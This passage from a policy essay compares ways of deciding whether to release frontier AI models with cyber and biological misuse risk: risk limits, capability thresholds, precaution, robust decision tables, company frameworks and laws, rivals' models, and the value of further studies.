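The main objection is that a limit is only as good as the risk estimate compared with it. If the limit were an added risk of 0.1 points a year, the release would be acceptable under the lowest forecast but not under the other two. A developer that chooses its own experts could choose the forecaster with the lowest estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of the attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total. They also want limits to inform decisions,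 not determine them, until estimates improve. A company that exceeded a limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Assessors must also state how much of the risk a limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The two versions are almost equally strict. But if an AI developer could apply a combined limit to each of three dangers separately, it could impose three times the intended risk without breaking the rule.

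A company that uses capability thresholds doesn't have to estimate the risk of each release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on such thresholds for now, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk. The three forecasters could all accept that a model had passed a test, even if they disagreed about the danger.

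But they would still disagree about where to put the threshold. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies seem to ask whether an ability *could* cause great harm, not how likely it is to. That can make a threshold too strict if few attackers can get access to the model, or too lax if many people are waiting to misuse a slightly weaker model.

Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer, so doubt counts against going ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, and accepts that such requirements slow releases. The best argument for putting the burden on developers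 is that they know the most about their models and profit from them. Precaution also stops developers from treating disagreement among experts as permission to proceed.

The objection is that nobody can prove a model safe, so a strict version of the rule would block every capable model, including those that help defenders. A loose version would let developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

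Precaution is easier to defend when it has a time limit. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a model to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The cost of a six-week delay is much easier to estimate than the risk. In the invented example, keeping the model from attackers for six weeks would avoid expected harm of about $6 million, $350 million or $1.2 billion, depending on the forecaster. Better safeguards after the delay would reduce expected harm further.

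In robust decision making, analysts start with the options and look for one that does acceptably however the uncertainty turns out. The table shows each option's price plus the expected harm from AI that remains, under the same three forecasts. The options include the $20 million safeguard that removes half of the added risk and a hypothetical $1 billion safeguard that removes 90% of it.

| Option | If 0.005% is right | If 0.3% is right | If 1% is right | Most it can exceed the best option by |
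|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0.05 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| $20 million safeguard | $0.045 billion | $1.52 billion | $5.02 billion | $3.02 billion |
| $1 billion safeguard | $1.005 billion | $1.3 billion | $2 billion | $0.96 billion |

The $1 billion safeguard is never more than $0.96 billion worse than the best choice, so a cautious person could choose it without deciding which forecaster is right. However, the result depends on whose forecasts are in the table. Without the 1% column, the $20 million safeguard would do better, because it would never be more than $0.22 billion worse than the best choice. People who can't agree on probabilities therefore still have to agree on which forecasts to take seriously. Analysts should repeat the comparison, leaving out one forecast at a time, to show readers whether the result depends on one person's forecast.

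Using several defences is another way to cope with disagreement, particularly about which step of an attack AI makes easier. In a podcast by RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes a strategy of nine measures against pandemics at least ten times as large as COVID-19. She argues that attackers might get around any single measure, but that all nine together create obstacles along the whole route to an attack. If one expert thinks AI mainly helps with planning and another thinks it mainly helps people obtain materials, a defence at each stage protects against both possibilities. Extra defences help much less if the same method defeats all of them.

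These rules can work together. Comparing costs with expected harm is enough when every forecaster's estimate supports the same decision. Capability thresholds are useful for prompting a closer look, and precaution makes most sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. For other decisions within the disputed range, a table of options at least shows the consequences of each mistake.

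### What companies and laws require

The leading developers mostly use capability thresholds, but their thresholds differ. This table combines the comparison by Anterola and colleagues with Anthropic's policy of July 2026:

| Company | Cyber | Biology | Comparison point, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None | Helps people with basic training make known weapons, or replaces scarce top specialists in making novel ones | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
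| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add harm on that scale | For cyber, a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks well-protected systems by itself | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make novel ones, or does all the technical work itself | For novices, the tools available in 2021 |

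OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

In April 2026 these differences led companies to treat similar models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack on a practice network in two of ten runs. OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber rule. A company can still act without such a rule, as Anthropic's later six-week delay shows, but outsiders then have no stated standard to hold it to.

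Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that would have covered both models. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on this network was distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of runs fixed in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough, however many runs fail. The rule's strictness therefore depends partly on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50.

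They also estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, far above their reference level of $1 billion. This central figure assumes that existing losses are $500 billion a year. Those losses could be as low as $100 billion, in which case the added harm would be about $13.6 billion, still well above the reference level. Nearly three-quarters of the central figure comes from low-skilled attackers. If better defences prevented all of that harm, more than $18 billion a year would remain.

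This is why cyber was tractable for them. As in the break-even example, a very rough estimate is enough if every plausible value falls on the same side of the threshold. But the calculation is less certain than it looks, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. Their $1 billion threshold is also strict, at only 0.2% of existing losses, and the main estimate doesn't subtract the losses that AI helps defenders prevent. The calculation is a better argument for closer scrutiny of public access than for a ban, and they don't intend it to determine releases.

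Researchers could compare their assumptions about cyberattacks with breach records and practice attacks, but they had almost no record of mass-casualty biological attacks against which to check experts' guesses.

There is also no biological equivalent of the practice network. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers every stage of an attack, that several companies accept and that models haven't already mastered, but found none. The closest were Anthropic's trials with experts, in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so both the near miss and the reversal could be chance, yet a firm rule at 2 would have made a major decision depend on such differences.

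Laws don't yet set a common limit either. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared by all companies. A developer with a vague framework is therefore harder to penalise. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider this threshold a useful first filter, but too crude a measure of risk to decide whether a model should be released.

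Murray and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers cyber-offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. This makes it broader than Anthropic's list of thresholds. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. OpenAI does the same in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

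### Should a developer count its rivals' models?

If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer could argue that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, and that holding it back would cost money without making anyone safer.

The argument can be correct. If 90% of the attackers whom a safeguard blocks switch to the rival's model, the safeguard in the first example is worth a tenth as much, or $2.5 million, $150 million and $500 million on the three forecasts. The $20 million version would then be worth buying on only the two higher forecasts.

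But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow in small steps, as in the lock-pick problem. If each new model raises the existing risk by 10%, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, would show the full increase.

Developers can also each skip a safeguard that would be worthwhile if all of them adopted it. Suppose that two companies offer equally capable models and attackers can switch freely between them. A safeguard at only one company would achieve nothing, so neither buys it. If both bought it, at $20 million each, their $40 million would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm on the middle forecast. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem if companies include their rivals' *future* models in the comparison, since each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others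 to.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. If a comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

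GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi. He welcomes the honesty but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust.

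The two comparisons suit different decisions. A developer deciding alone needs to know what its safeguard would achieve given what attackers can already use. A regulator can require the same safeguard from everyone, so it should compare total risk with its level at a fixed date. Developers should publish both figures. They should also distinguish between rivals' models that anyone can download and those a company could still restrict, because only the downloadable models are certain to remain available to attackers.

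### Which study to fund next

More research is worth paying for if its result could change the decision. Suppose an official must decide whether to buy the $1 billion safeguard that removes half of the risk AI adds, and considers the three forecasts equally likely. The safeguard's average value across the forecasts is about $2.2 billion, so without further evidence she should buy it. A study that proved the lowest forecast right would save her $975 million, the $1 billion price minus the $25 million of protection she would give up. The chance of that result is one in three, so a perfect study would be worth up to $325 million.

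A study that only distinguished 0.3% from 1% would be worth nothing to her, because she would buy the safeguard either way. If the safeguard cost $3 billion, she would decline it by default, and only evidence for the 1% forecast could change her mind.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest uncertainties and the evaluations that would have the greatest impact. Evaluating the largest uncertainty won't always have the greatest impact, because people can be very uncertain about something that doesn't affect their decision.

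A repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial passes this test. Conditional estimates from forecasters who studied that trial imply that AI would add about 0.4 points to the yearly risk of a large outbreak if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, but only about 0.05 points if the uplift were 1.4-fold. The $1 billion safeguard breaks even at 0.2 points, so only the first result would justify it. A trial of the same size would very probably detect a fivefold difference. It still couldn't distinguish a 1.4-fold uplift from none, but that wouldn't matter here because neither would justify the safeguard.

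If the large uplift has a 10% chance and the 1.4-fold uplift a 90% chance (invented numbers), the safeguard is worth about $425 million on average, and the official should decline it for now. The trial would give her a 10% chance of discovering that the safeguard is worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. That makes the trial worth about $100 million, compared with the $1.9 million the first one cost. It is worth this much only if it finishes before she decides or she can change her decision afterwards.

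She should also ask what attackers do after they are blocked. If 90% of them switch to another model, the $1 billion safeguard is worth only $500 million even on the highest forecast, and she shouldn't buy it whatever the result of the laboratory trial. Developers could start investigating this with their existing records of users who return after losing their accounts, but they would need rivals' records to see who had moved elsewhere.
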